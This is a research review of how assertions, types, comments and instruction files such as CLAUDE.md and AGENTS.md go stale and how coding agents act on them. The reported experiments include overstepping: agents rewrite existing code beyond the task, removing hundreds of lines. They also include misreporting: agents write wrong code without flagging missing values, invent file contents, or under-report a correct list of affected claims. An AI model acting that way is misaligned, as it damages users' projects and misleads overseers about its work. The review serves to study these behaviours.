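Studies of defects in real projects come closer to answering that question, but they are harder to interpret. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006), in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, found that in two Microsoft components, files with a higher density of assertions tended to have a lower density of faults. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that functions with assertions had slightly fewer defects in their much larger sample. Kochhar and Lo repeated part of that study on Java projects and again found a small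 association. Hall, Shippey and colleagues, in *Assert use and defectiveness in industrial code*, found only limited support for the association in the test classes of two telecom systems.

Even where the association exists, the assertions may not be the cause. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that developers who add assertions to a function tend to have written more of it and to have more experience with it. These developers would probably make fewer mistakes anyway. The study also identified bug fixes by searching change descriptions for words such as "bug", "fix" and "error", which is imprecise.

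It found that, as the number of developers working on a function rose, adding assertions was associated with fewer new bugs. This result is especially relevant to stateless agents because a function edited by many people, most of whom did not write it, is probably the closest human equivalent to a function that passes through many sessions.

Casalnuovo and colleagues also summarise two controlled experiments by Müller and others, in which computer science graduate students programmed with and without assertions. The experiments found some evidence that assertions reduced the effort of extending existing code and increased the effort of writing new code. This would make sense if assertions take effort to write and help the next person who works on the code. The experiments were too small to be conclusive.

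### What types catch

JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, does not require types, but programmers can add them using tools. In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr estimated how many bugs types would prevent. They collected 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public projects, restored the code to its state just before each fix, and added type annotations by hand. Two type checkers, Flow and TypeScript, each reported an error for about 15% of the bugs.

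The figure could be too low, because these bugs had already got past whatever testing and review the projects had. Types might also have caught mistakes that developers fixed before anyone else saw them. The figure could also be too high, because the researchers knew where each bug was when they wrote the annotations, and a developer in the middle of a project would not. Either way, the type checkers missed most of the bugs, and they would also miss the rounded-down shares of the restaurant bill.

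Comparisons of whole programming languages have been more contentious. In 2014 Ray, Posnett and colleagues published *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub*, which covered 729 projects in 17 languages and reported a modest association between stricter typing and fewer bug fixes. Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues tried to reproduce the analysis in 2019. They found a significant association with defects for only four of the 11 languages for which the original had reported one, and the effects were very small. Some of the files that the first study had counted as TypeScript were translations of user interface text with the same file extension. Berger's team also found that many of the supposed bug fixes, which the first study had identified by keyword search, were not bug fixes. Casalnuovo and colleagues used a similar search, so their results on assertions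 are open to the same doubt.

*An Empirical Study on the Impact of Static Typing on Software Maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 33 people worked on programming tasks with and without declared types. Types helped them use unfamiliar, undocumented code and fix type errors, but made no measurable difference to fixing errors in the program's behavior. The result on undocumented code is encouraging for stateless agents, because they are always working on unfamiliar code. But an agent can read code much faster than a person can, so it may need the help less.

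### How comments age

*LLMCup* (Ge, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a change to a function in JetBrains' Android tools. The function loaded a list of identifiers from a file and returned their names, until a developer rewrote it to store the names and return only true or false. The developer had to change the declared return type, because otherwise the Java program would not have compiled. Nothing required a change to the comment, which said that the function "returns the list of their names". The developer removed that phrase but did not add what the function now returned. Two earlier programs for updating comments left the false phrase in place when given the same edit.

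In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2019) traced how code and comments changed together in the histories of 1,500 Java projects. They also read 500 commits (recorded sets of changes) to classify the inconsistencies that developers had fixed. This method can show which edits tend to leave comments outdated, but the classification includes only problems that somebody noticed.

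A cruder test can find some of the others. Tan, Wagner and Treude, in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, searched for names that remained in a project's documentation after they had disappeared from its code. Most of the more than 3,000 projects they analysed had contained at least one such reference at some point. The test is fast enough to run after every change, but it can't detect a false sentence about a function that still exists.

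The best estimate of how often documentation contradicts code comes from *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular, actively maintained projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. A program flagged possible contradictions between the code and its documentation, and a researcher checked every flagged function. The researcher confirmed contradictions in 211 functions, or 11% of the sample. In one, the documentation promised the highest index plus one, but the code returned the highest index. Nobody checked the unflagged functions, so the true share is probably higher. In a separate set of 52 functions that two researchers labelled in full, the program found 71% of the inconsistent ones. If that rate held generally, the true share would be about 15%, but the rate is based on only a handful of inconsistent functions.

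The 11% is several times the rate of wrong contracts in EiffelBase, but the comparison is loose. The two studies used different languages and different ways of finding errors, and both probably missed some. Documentation also tends to make more claims than a contract does, so it has more chances to be wrong. The 11% cannot replace the invented 3% in the model, because it is the share of functions with false documentation at one moment, not the rate at which documentation becomes false. Some of that documentation may have been false from the start.

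False comments matter only if they lead to mistakes. Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, used a language model to classify code changes by whether the code and comments still agreed afterwards. Changes that left them inconsistent were about 1.5 times as likely to lead to a bug, and the association was strongest soon after the change. The comments may have misled people, but the association could also arise because developers in a hurry both forget to update comments and write bugs.

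### Programs that look for false comments

If a program could reliably detect false comments, comments would gain much of the advantage that contracts have. An early attempt was *iComment* (2007), by Tan, Yuan and colleagues, which extracted rules, such as that a caller must hold a certain lock, from comments in Linux and three other large programs. It found 60 genuine contradictions between comments and code, of which 33 were errors in the code and 27 were errors in the comments. Xu and colleagues give its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, as 0.61.

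Language models can read any kind of comment, but they are poor at finding inconsistencies between comments and code when simply asked to. When Xu and colleagues asked two models to do this, the models flagged between 82% and 97% of the functions, often because the documentation left out some detail of the code, as documentation is meant to do. *DocPrism* therefore makes the model sort its findings into documented behavior that the code does not implement, direct contradictions, and details that the documentation omits, and then discards the omissions. This reduced the share of flagged functions to 17%, with a precision of 0.63.

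C4RLLaMA, a model trained for this task, had a precision of 0.83 on a widely used test set but 0.08 on 500 real Java functions, all of which it flagged. The test set paired old comments with new code in combinations that never occurred in any project.

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) checks code against its comments. A language model writes tests from the documentation alone, and the tool runs them on the existing code. A failure could mean that the code and documentation disagree, or that the model wrote a bad test. To distinguish the two, the model also writes a new version of the function from the documentation. The tool reports an inconsistency only if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, and no test does the reverse.

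The tool found an example in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. The documentation for a function that checks whether a text starts with a given prefix described it as case-insensitive. The function was actually case-sensitive, but the comparison that showed this was several calls away in other functions. A test based on the documentation would check that "HELLO World!" starts with "hell", and would fail. The developers fixed this by changing one word of the documentation.

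To evaluate the tool, Kiecker and colleagues read 4,474 commits looking for corrections to documentation and found 71 inconsistent functions that they could still run. They tested the tool on these and on the 71 corrected versions. It reported 15 of the inconsistent functions and wrongly reported two of the consistent ones, so its precision was 0.88. But its recall, the share of real inconsistencies it found, was only 0.21.

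Real projects contain many more true comments than false ones, which makes the precision worse. With 639 consistent functions instead of 71, the tool still finds 15 inconsistencies but raises about 24 false alarms, and its precision drops to 0.39. In general, let *π* be the share of comments that are false, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of true comments that the tool wrongly flags. The precision is then

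*rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Even a small *f* matters when *π* is small. The results on current code in nine projects fit this pattern, with 30 correct reports and 44 false ones. The maintainers fixed ten of the 13 problems that Kiecker and colleagues considered serious enough to report.

These detectors used models much weaker than those available in late 2026, and newer models may do better. At the published error rates, an agent that relied on CASCADE would miss about four out of five false comments. Ordinary tests also miss errors, but they give the same result every time they run on the same code, and someone has usually decided in advance what they should require.

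### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its guidance system reused software from the older Ariane 4. One calculation in that software, which served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large for the format. The guidance computer detected the error and shut down, as its specification required. Its backup, running the same software, had already failed in the same way. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engines to one side.

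According to the official inquiry, the engineers of the original software had identified seven conversions that could overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because they had concluded, correctly, that the values could not get that large on Ariane 4. But the source code that the next team reused did not include this reasoning, and the assumption that made the code safe was buried in a large body of project documents.

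Jézéquel and Meyer argued in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* (1997) that a precondition requiring the conversion function's input to be no larger than the maximum would probably have prevented the accident. Anyone reusing the function would have known what to check, and tests could have detected a violation. They considered it reckless to reuse software without such a contract.

Garlington, an engineer who worked on flight control software, disagreed in a detailed critique of the article. The assumption was already in the project's documents, and putting it in the code would not necessarily have brought it to the attention of anyone who knew Ariane 5's trajectory. An assertion would not have failed in testing either, because nobody tested the guidance system with that trajectory before the flight. During the flight, a failed assertion would have raised an error, which is what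 happened anyway. Extra checks would also have used computing time that the engineers were trying to save.

Garlington is right about runtime assertions, because the dangerous value first occurred in flight. The case for a written precondition is stronger, because the precondition would have been in the code that the new team copied and not in a separate document. The case is stronger still if a verifier checks every caller. To prove that the input stays below 32,767, somebody has to state how fast the rocket can move sideways, and the requirements for the guidance system did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. The missing figure would have blocked the proof months before the launch. This assumes that the team was willing to do that much verification and that the figure eventually supplied was correct.

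The inherited code also continued the calculation after lift-off, which Ariane 5 did not need. No contract on the conversion would have revealed this, but a note explaining why the calculation continued might have. On Ariane 4, it let engineers restart a countdown quickly after a late interruption, a reason that no longer applied.

### From people to agents

Every time it starts, an agent without memory is in much the same position as the team that inherited the Ariane 4 software. The Ariane 5 accident therefore supports the argument for contracts, but it is only one case, and people have retold it because it fits that argument so well.

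The larger studies have a different weakness, which is that teams that write contracts also differ from other teams in skill, in the kind of software they build and in how much they care about correctness. Adding contracts to an agent's project would not reproduce those differences. This objection applies much less to the experiments by Polikarpova and colleagues and by Gao, Bird and Barr, because in both a program ran the checks on existing code. Their results depend on what the checks contained, and a contract that catches a misplaced list element will catch it whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty line.

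Findings about how well people cope with bad records are less likely to apply to agents. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, summarise earlier research showing that human developers rely more on code and colleagues than on documentation. Someone who suspects a comment is wrong can ask its author, or may remember the change that made it false. A stateless agent can do neither, so false comments could mislead it more often than the figures for people suggest. Developers also neglect comments partly because updating them is tedious, whereas an agent can rewrite a comment in seconds, so its comments may go stale at a different, possibly lower, rate.

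Developers also protect checks because they remember why they added them. A developer who spent three days tracing the missing cent is unlikely to delete the assertion that guards against it, and will object if a colleague tries. An agent's next session has no memory of that work. If the assertion blocks its task, it has to decide from the text alone whether the assertion is still a requirement or is left over from earlier code. Even with the advantage of memory, people deleted or changed about two thirds of the assertions in the C and C++ projects.

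## How agents use written notes, current and out of date

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md provide the best evidence of how quickly notes go stale in projects that agents maintain. People and agents both edit these files, and many public projects keep every past version.

### How often instruction files are wrong

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched the instruction files of 356 public repositories for names of functions, files and libraries that had since disappeared from the code. They used a search that Tan, Wagner and Treude had developed for ordinary documentation, and it found at least one such name in 82 repositories (23.0%). Of the 18,048 names that existed in the code when the instruction file was first added, the search reported only 230 (1.27%) as missing. One of the researchers inspected 50 of these by hand and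 found that only 32 were clearly genuine cases. The search also missed any name added to the file later. Treude and Baltes therefore present the 23% as evidence that the search works on instruction files, not as a measure of how common the problem is.

A larger survey covers both facts and promises. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, examined 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 projects. The files contained 41,090 statements of fact about where things are, such as that the database code is in a certain folder. A program could not find 5.3% of these paths. But the program also picked up paths that were only examples, and in a hand-checked sample of the missing ones, 42% were real errors. The estimated error rate is therefore

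0.053 × 0.42 ≈ 2.2%.

For README files, the introductions that projects provide for human readers, the estimate was 3.5%.

Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 correct path statements through the projects' histories. Changes to the code made about 1% of them false per month. In a project with 20 sessions a month, that is about 0.05% per session, so the 3% per session used in the model of stale notes was far too high for paths. The model also left out corrections, whereas developers or their agents corrected 61% of the stale paths, most often in the same commit that moved the code. The remaining 39% were still wrong at the end of the study, a median of 59 days after the path had disappeared.

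The promises were less reliable. The files contained 184 checkable rules about which parts of a project may use which others, for instance that the core must not import the user interface. Reviewers confirmed that 33 of these rules (18%) were already broken the day they were written, and nearly all stayed broken. One file banned a standard data-handling library from business code that imported it in 107 places. Several of the broken rules describe a planned move away from an old library. They are correct as guidance for new code, but most of the files don't mention that the old code doesn't comply. If these rules had been automated checks, they would have failed immediately, and whoever wrote them would have had to fix the code or list the exceptions.

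Neither survey covers statements about style or behaviour, which are harder to check automatically. Such statements do go stale in well-maintained projects. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a case at Supabase, a database company. After its developers moved a dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, a file for agents still specified version 18 for 13 days.

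### Whether agents check what they read

A false line does little harm if agents compare it with the code before acting on it. Gao and Chen looked for such checks in the logs of 557 real coding sessions and did not find a single case in which an agent visibly checked code against a document. The logs contained 3,033 interactions with documentation, 60.5% of them with instruction files or the agents' own working notes, such as plans and progress logs. After consulting a document, agents ran a test within the next three actions 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other moments. A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the stage of the work.

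The logs record only actions, such as opening a file or running a command, so they don't show whether an agent, in its reasoning, compared a document with the code. Experiments that give agents a false line and examine the resulting code can reveal more.

### When a convention is out of date

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) built a project whose written engineering standard contradicted its existing code. For example, the standard required amounts of money in whole cents, while the code divided them as floating-point numbers. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every disputed point. To check whether the agents just preferred whole cents, the researchers reversed the conflict. The agents then wrote floating-point arithmetic, as the standard now required, next to code that handled cents correctly.

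The researchers also compared a correct standard, a wrong one and none at all, with ten trials each. The agents chose the better form in every decision with the correct standard and in none with the wrong one. With no standard, and only code that demonstrated the better form, they chose it 33% of the time. An outdated standard was therefore worse than none. But the results also support using notes, because agents with no standard got two thirds of the decisions wrong even though they could have copied the right pattern from the code.

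Suppose the restaurant's CLAUDE.md still has a rule, written before `split_bill` existed, that amounts should be in dollars and decimal fractions. An agent adding a function for tips would probably follow it. A type checker would report an error only if the new function passed such an amount to `split_bill`.

Xu and Wu tested more conventions by building 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests and a request for a new feature. In every project, the instruction file prescribed one set of conventions and the existing code consistently followed another, for instance by logging status messages instead of printing them. Each feature required four or five such choices. For each of the 16 kinds of convention, the file prescribed one option in some projects and the opposite option in others, so a model's own preferences could not explain the overall result. Claude Code, running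 Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, worked on every project several times, for 320 runs in total. Half the runs included an extra sentence intended to prevent the problem.

Without that sentence, 90.1% of the choices (649 of 720) followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the file and the code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, and in those runs 86% of its choices still followed the file. In one reply it listed four existing modules that used logging and other conventions, and described the modules, not the file, as out of line. Claude Code followed the file less than half the time only in choices about money and configuration.

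Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. In one project it replaced a type called Column, which listed the permitted values, with plain text constants, and the original tests could no longer load the type they needed. Xu and Wu restored the original tests after every run, and these tests caught the damage from the stale note by failing in 17 of the 20 runs with rewrites. In ordinary use nobody restores the tests, and an agent that rewrites nine files might also change the tests to match.

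### Why the file prevails over the code

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the two sources reach the model. Suppose a team prints its status messages, and somebody records this in CLAUDE.md as an instruction to use `print()`. The line describes the code but is worded as a command, and it remains a command after the team switches to logging and the description becomes false.

Claude Code places CLAUDE.md in a user message, with a preface requiring the model to follow the instructions "exactly as written". The model sees the code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. AI companies train their models to prioritize users' instructions over tool output, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The same training leads the model to prioritize an outdated line in CLAUDE.md over the code.

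If this explanation is right, another instruction should be able to reverse the outcome. Xu and Wu tested this by adding a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project. The sentence required the agent to follow the existing code's conventions wherever documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Neither agent rewrote existing code, the tests passed in all 160 runs, and both agents reported conflicts every time.

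The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because an agent with an explicit rule for settling a conflict would probably obey the rule whatever had caused its earlier choices. A stricter test would present the same outdated line once as an instruction and once as tool output. The experiment makes it unlikely that the strongly worded preface in Claude Code is the cause, because Codex CLI adds no such preface and followed the file even more often.

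### When a path or command is out of date

An agent that prints a message instead of logging it gets no error. An agent that uses a path that no longer exists usually does. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three outdated lines from real projects:

- In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, AGENTS.md contained a command for running certain tests, which had moved to another folder in July 2026.
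- In aghub, a project written in Rust, CLAUDE.md listed the steps for adding a component and placed the new code in a folder that no longer existed.
- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the instruction files named the wrong location for a piece of code.

The researchers planted bugs in the three projects to create 22 repair tasks. Two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, worked on every task with the line left stale, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent used the old path.

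| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The differences between the projects depended largely on the tasks. Every repair in pyflow ended with a test, so nearly every agent needed the command. In aghub, agents used the stale folder most often when the bug report was vague and gave them no other place to start. None of the tasks in cog required the code that the stale line described, so the count of zero does not mean agents would ignore such a line if they needed it.

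Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. The stale test command mainly affected how they checked the repair. Because the old folder no longer existed, the command ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had passed its output through another program to shorten it, and that program finished normally, so the system reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check after the repair ran no tests, which never happened with the corrected command.

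The agents could usually still read the message that no tests had run, and they recovered quickly. In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent then found the current one, typically within two more actions. With the stale command, Sonnet took about two more actions per run, 7.8 instead of 5.8. Mehtiyev and colleagues could not detect an overall increase for Haiku, whose runs varied much more.

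The failed test command is a problem for checkable annotations as well as notes, because agents learn how to run the tests from a line that no program checks. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that the agent's software should flag missing paths when it loads an instruction file, and that an agent should treat "no tests ran" as a failure. They didn't test either remedy.

No agent repaired an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Of the 133 final replies from runs that had used an old path, only 21 mentioned the mismatch and none proposed correcting it. The next session would therefore read the same false line. The task was only to fix a bug, and agents do edit such files at other times. Gao and Chen counted 692 proposed changes by agents that included an edit to an AGENTS.md file.

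Mohammadi and colleagues recommend deleting an outdated convention file instead of leaving it. Deletion helps less for a command that agents need. Without a test command, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests and took 7.8 actions, as many as with the outdated command.

### What accurate notes add

Notes are most valuable when the code doesn't contain the information agents need. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project with two interchangeable login modules, only one of which the team had approved. Nothing in the code showed which. Without a note, the agents called the choice a tie, guessed, and picked the wrong module every time, but they always picked the right one when they had a note from an earlier session. There were only five runs per condition for each model, but the result is unsurprising because agents can't recover an unrecorded decision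 from the code.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured what happens when such facts are missing. In one experiment, eight parts of a task each depended on a value stored in its own file, and each part had four tests. In the median trial, eight of the 32 tests failed when two values were removed, 16 failed when four were removed, and all 32 failed when all eight were removed. The agents often did not report the missing values. With every value removed, Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight trials, but Codex CLI with GPT-5 never did and confidently wrote wrong code instead. Claude Haiku sometimes created the missing file and invented its contents.

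In the same study, agents used a fact just as reliably when 128,000 characters of other text separated it from the edit as when the two were close together. In seven further trials, the agent received 16 rules at the start and still followed all of them after as many as 96 unrelated tasks. These results suggest that agents don't lose track of notes in a long context, but the tasks were artificial, and success rates were so high throughout that a small decline would not have been visible.

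On ordinary programming tasks, instruction files have made much less difference. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 300 tasks from a standard benchmark and 138 new ones from projects whose developers had written instruction files. Files generated by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the old tasks and 2 points on the new ones. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Each of these changes could be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also increased the average cost of a task by at least 20%.

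The agents paid attention to the files, using the Python tool uv about 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But the project overviews in most of the generated files did not help agents find the relevant code any sooner. An agent can discover a project's layout by looking at it, so recording the layout saved little.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex CLI passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. With only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the study would often have missed even a large effect. Khatri therefore examined the runs that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. In one task, the program should have renewed a login before it expired, but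 the agent made it retry after a failure instead. This example is less clear than Khatri suggests, because a promise such as "renew logins before they expire" would have told the agent what to do. The project's instruction file did not help with this task, and the study did not test notes written for particular tasks.

One specific warning in Khatri's study did change how an agent worked. The instruction file of a project called opshin included a note that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task, compared with 3.7 without it, and finished about a quarter sooner. This result is based on five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after the experiment.

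The evidence is mixed on whether instruction files save time and money. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex repeat 124 small changes from real projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. The file reduced median running time by 28.6% and the median amount of text produced by 16.6%. The researchers looked at 50 of the changes to check that they were real attempts, but did not evaluate whether the changes were correct. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files made Codex more expensive, and Khatri found no difference in its running time. The three studies used different tasks and model versions, so it is not clear which of these differences matters.

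### Notes that an agent has to look up

Agents receive instruction files automatically but have to search a store for other notes. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) tested such notes with a memory tool called Vectr. The agent's task was to add a feature to Apache Camel, a large Java project, and Saha had put four notes in the store that a previous session could plausibly have left. In one run, the agent had tools for searching the store and instructions on how to use them, but it finished after 114 turns without ever searching.

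In two other runs, the agent's software inserted an index of the notes at the start and delivered one note when the agent first opened the file that note concerned. The agents used what they received, and one began by opening the three notes in the index. The runs took 95 and 102 turns, but with so few runs these counts could be due to chance. Agents without any notes also completed the feature, so the task did not show that the notes were necessary.

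Saha concludes that agents do not use memory voluntarily, but a single run is too little evidence for that. In the real sessions that Gao and Chen studied, agents searched or opened their working notes 382 times. An agent may be more likely to open a plan kept with the project's files than to query a separate memory store.

Facts can also disappear within a session, because the agent's software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary when the context window fills up. Saha stated ten facts once at the start of a very long session and forced 108 summaries. The facts were missing from the first summary and from nearly all the later ones. When the software inserted the facts again after each summary, they reached the agent every time.

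Vectr also uses an anchor. If a file has changed since somebody wrote a note about it, Vectr adds a warning when it delivers the note. In one run, the agent edited a file, later received the old note with this warning, and replaced the note. A failing test doesn't need separate delivery, because the error appears in the output of a command that agents often run anyway.

### How strong the defence of prose is

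The best argument these studies offer for notes is that agents usually follow them. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 later commits that could have broken one of the rules in their sample, and confirmed that only 14 did. Five of the 14 were among the 1,728 commits that showed signs of an agent's involvement. Rules written in plain prose therefore seem to be broken only rarely in day-to-day work. But the study did not compare these projects with similar ones that had no written rules, and many of the commits may have had no reason to use the banned code.

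Another point in favor of prose is that agents need few extra actions to recover from stale paths. They recover because the missing path causes an error, or at least an odd message, so the file system acts as a checker for that part of the note. A stale convention causes no such error, and in Xu and Wu's experiment Claude Code mostly followed it even after noticing the conflict. Agents also have to repeat the recovery in each session until someone corrects the note. If a stale command adds two actions per session, it adds 2,000 over a thousand sessions, all of which could be avoided by editing one line.

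The unchanged success rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because the studies measured success with tests. Claude Code passed every test in all of Xu and Wu's runs, including runs where most of its choices contradicted the project's conventions. This is a limitation of checks as much as a criticism of notes. The projects had tests for what the code does, but nobody had written one that would fail if new code printed a message instead of logging it.

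Xu and Wu's sentence is the most practical defence because it takes almost no effort to use and does not require anyone to find the stale line first. But requiring a list of inconsistencies could lead the agent to inspect the instruction file in every session. Every project in the experiment contained real conflicts, so the study does not show how many false alarms the sentence would cause in a project with an accurate file.

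The sentence also assumes that the code is right. It always was in Xu and Wu's projects, but in many of the projects with broken rules, the file described changes that the team wanted and had not finished making. An agent that followed the code there would add a 108th import of the library that the team was trying to remove. Similarly, if an earlier session rounded the shares down in `split_bill`, an agent that gives existing code priority over the comment could mistake the missing cent for a convention and repeat it in the next function. A test of the sum of the shares would fail whichever source the agent trusted.

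## Experiments that compare checked records with prose notes

The experiments with stale instruction files show what agents do when a note is false. Testing whether checked records would serve agents better requires giving notes to some sessions and checked records to others, with the same code and task. Hsu and colleagues came closest to this in August 2026 with EA-Graph, a memory tool built on anchors.

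### An anchor on every value

In one experiment, an agent maintains a port, a copy of a program rewritten in another programming language. The agent starts with a record that every function of the port agrees with the original. Then a new version of the original arrives. No file is missing and everything still compiles, but some values in the program's tables have changed, so part of the record is now false. The agent has to find out which part.

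Fingerprinting whole files is too coarse to show which claims a change affects. In the test projects, about 88 of the 96 recorded claims depended on a file in which something had changed, but only about 17 depended on the changed content itself. EA-Graph therefore fingerprints each value or piece of logic that a function uses. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a price table has a base rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80. One function uses the base rate and another uses the VIP rate, and each claim is anchored to its own entry. If the VIP rate changes, the claim about the base rate remains valid. Programs often refer to such entries by other names defined elsewhere, so EA-Graph first traces each name back to its entry.

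When the new version arrives, each claim has one of three outcomes:

- **Unaffected:** everything the function uses is the same as before.
- **Affected:** something the function uses has changed, and the new content is available.
- **Unprovable:** something has changed, but the new content is missing.

If the new price table arrives without its VIP rate, the agent cannot determine whether the port is still correct. EA-Graph withdraws the claim but leaves the code unchanged, with its last verified rate of 0.80.

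The tool can detect every relevant change only if every value that the function reads has an anchor. If the function reads a value without one, that value can change without any warning, and the claim will still look sound.

### The test projects

Hsu and colleagues had a program generate the test projects, because in a real project nobody has a full list of the claims that a change makes false, and the model may have seen the code during training. The version history can also reveal the answer. In an early round, 19 of 24 sessions compared the new version with the previous one, and another used the files' modification dates. The final experiment removed both clues.

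Each project had 96 small functions in 12 modules. The original was in Python, which the agent could read but not run, and the port was in TypeScript. The new version changed about 18 pieces of data, swapped two steps in one function and withheld three definitions. The agent had to update the port and classify all 96 claims. A hidden set of 576 tests then checked the port.

The experiment had one session for each combination of seven projects, two models and three record conditions, or 42 in total. A third of the sessions had the anchored claims and a tool to recheck them, a third had a file of prose notes, and a third had no record. The notes had a line for each function, recording that someone had checked it and where. They covered the same 96 functions as the anchored claims and were just as accurate when the session began.

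The main measure was the F1 score of the list of claims that a session reported as affected or unprovable. The score combines the list's precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 for a perfect list and low if either precision or recall is low. If 17 claims belong on the list and a session lists all 96, its recall is 1, its precision is 17/96, and its F1 is about 0.30.

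### Results with two models

The table shows the median F1 over the seven projects.

| Record | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored claims | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Prose notes | 0.270 | 0.971 |
| No record | 0.286 | 1.000 |

With Haiku, the smaller model, the anchored claims beat both alternatives in all seven projects. If the kind of record made no difference, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (½)⁷, or about 1.6%. Hsu and colleagues fixed the measure and the expected direction in advance, but chose the exact statistical test after the runs. Prose notes did no better than no record, and Haiku's median result with them was slightly worse than the result it would have got by listing every claim.

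With Sonnet, sessions with anchored claims again scored perfectly in every project. But sessions with prose notes or no record also scored perfectly in several projects, which left only four untied projects for the comparison with notes and three for the comparison with no record. Sessions with anchored claims scored higher in all of these, but the probabilities of such a one-sided result by chance are 2 × (½)⁴ = 12.5% and 2 × (½)³ = 25%, so neither planned comparison was statistically significant. Two of the sessions without anchors relied on leftover files from an even older version, which lowered their scores to about 0.7. The gap would probably have been smaller without this flaw.

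Sonnet did well without anchors because it could compare the old values still in the port with the new original and work out what had changed. Haiku could have done the same, but only one of its 14 sessions without anchors got a high score that way. A capable model can therefore replace a missing record with its own analysis, as the defenders of unrecorded facts argue. The analysis was unusually easy in these projects because the data were plain values and the whole original was short enough to read in one session. Complicated real code would make the analysis harder, but it would also make complete anchors harder to maintain. The experiment did not measure how much work the sessions took, so it can't show whether the anchors saved Sonnet any.

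The experiment also doesn't show how much of Haiku's improvement came from automatic checking and how much came from recording more information. Unlike the notes, the anchored record preserved the content against which someone had checked each claim, and a program made the comparison. A note such as "checked with a VIP rate of 0.80" would have preserved that content without the automatic comparison, but the experiment didn't include notes like that.

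The wording of the task also mattered. In an early version, the task was to identify which functions were affected by "something they depend on", and the agent took this to include any change in a file that the function used. The median for anchored claims was 0.67, and there was hardly any difference between the kinds of record. The median rose to 1.000 with instructions to judge each function by the specific values and logic it used.

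### From a correct warning to a correct repair

The F1 scores mostly measure whether the record stays true, or at least whether a session can tell which parts of it are still true. Whether the agent acts on this information is a separate question. All 14 sessions with anchored claims consulted the tool before they changed the port, and 13 of them reported exactly the list it produced. In the remaining session, Haiku received the correct list of 18 claims, argued against including most of them, and reported only four, for an F1 of 0.364. Nothing in the set-up prevented it from filing the shorter list.

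Another Haiku session correctly identified all 17 affected or unprovable claims, but then broke the port by regenerating the entire data file and changing the order of an operation. The port had passed 520 of the 576 hidden tests before the session and none afterwards. In an ordinary project, the agent could have run a test suite and seen the damage immediately. Anchors detect changes in what a claim depends on, but they can't detect errors in the agent's new code, so a project that uses them still needs tests.

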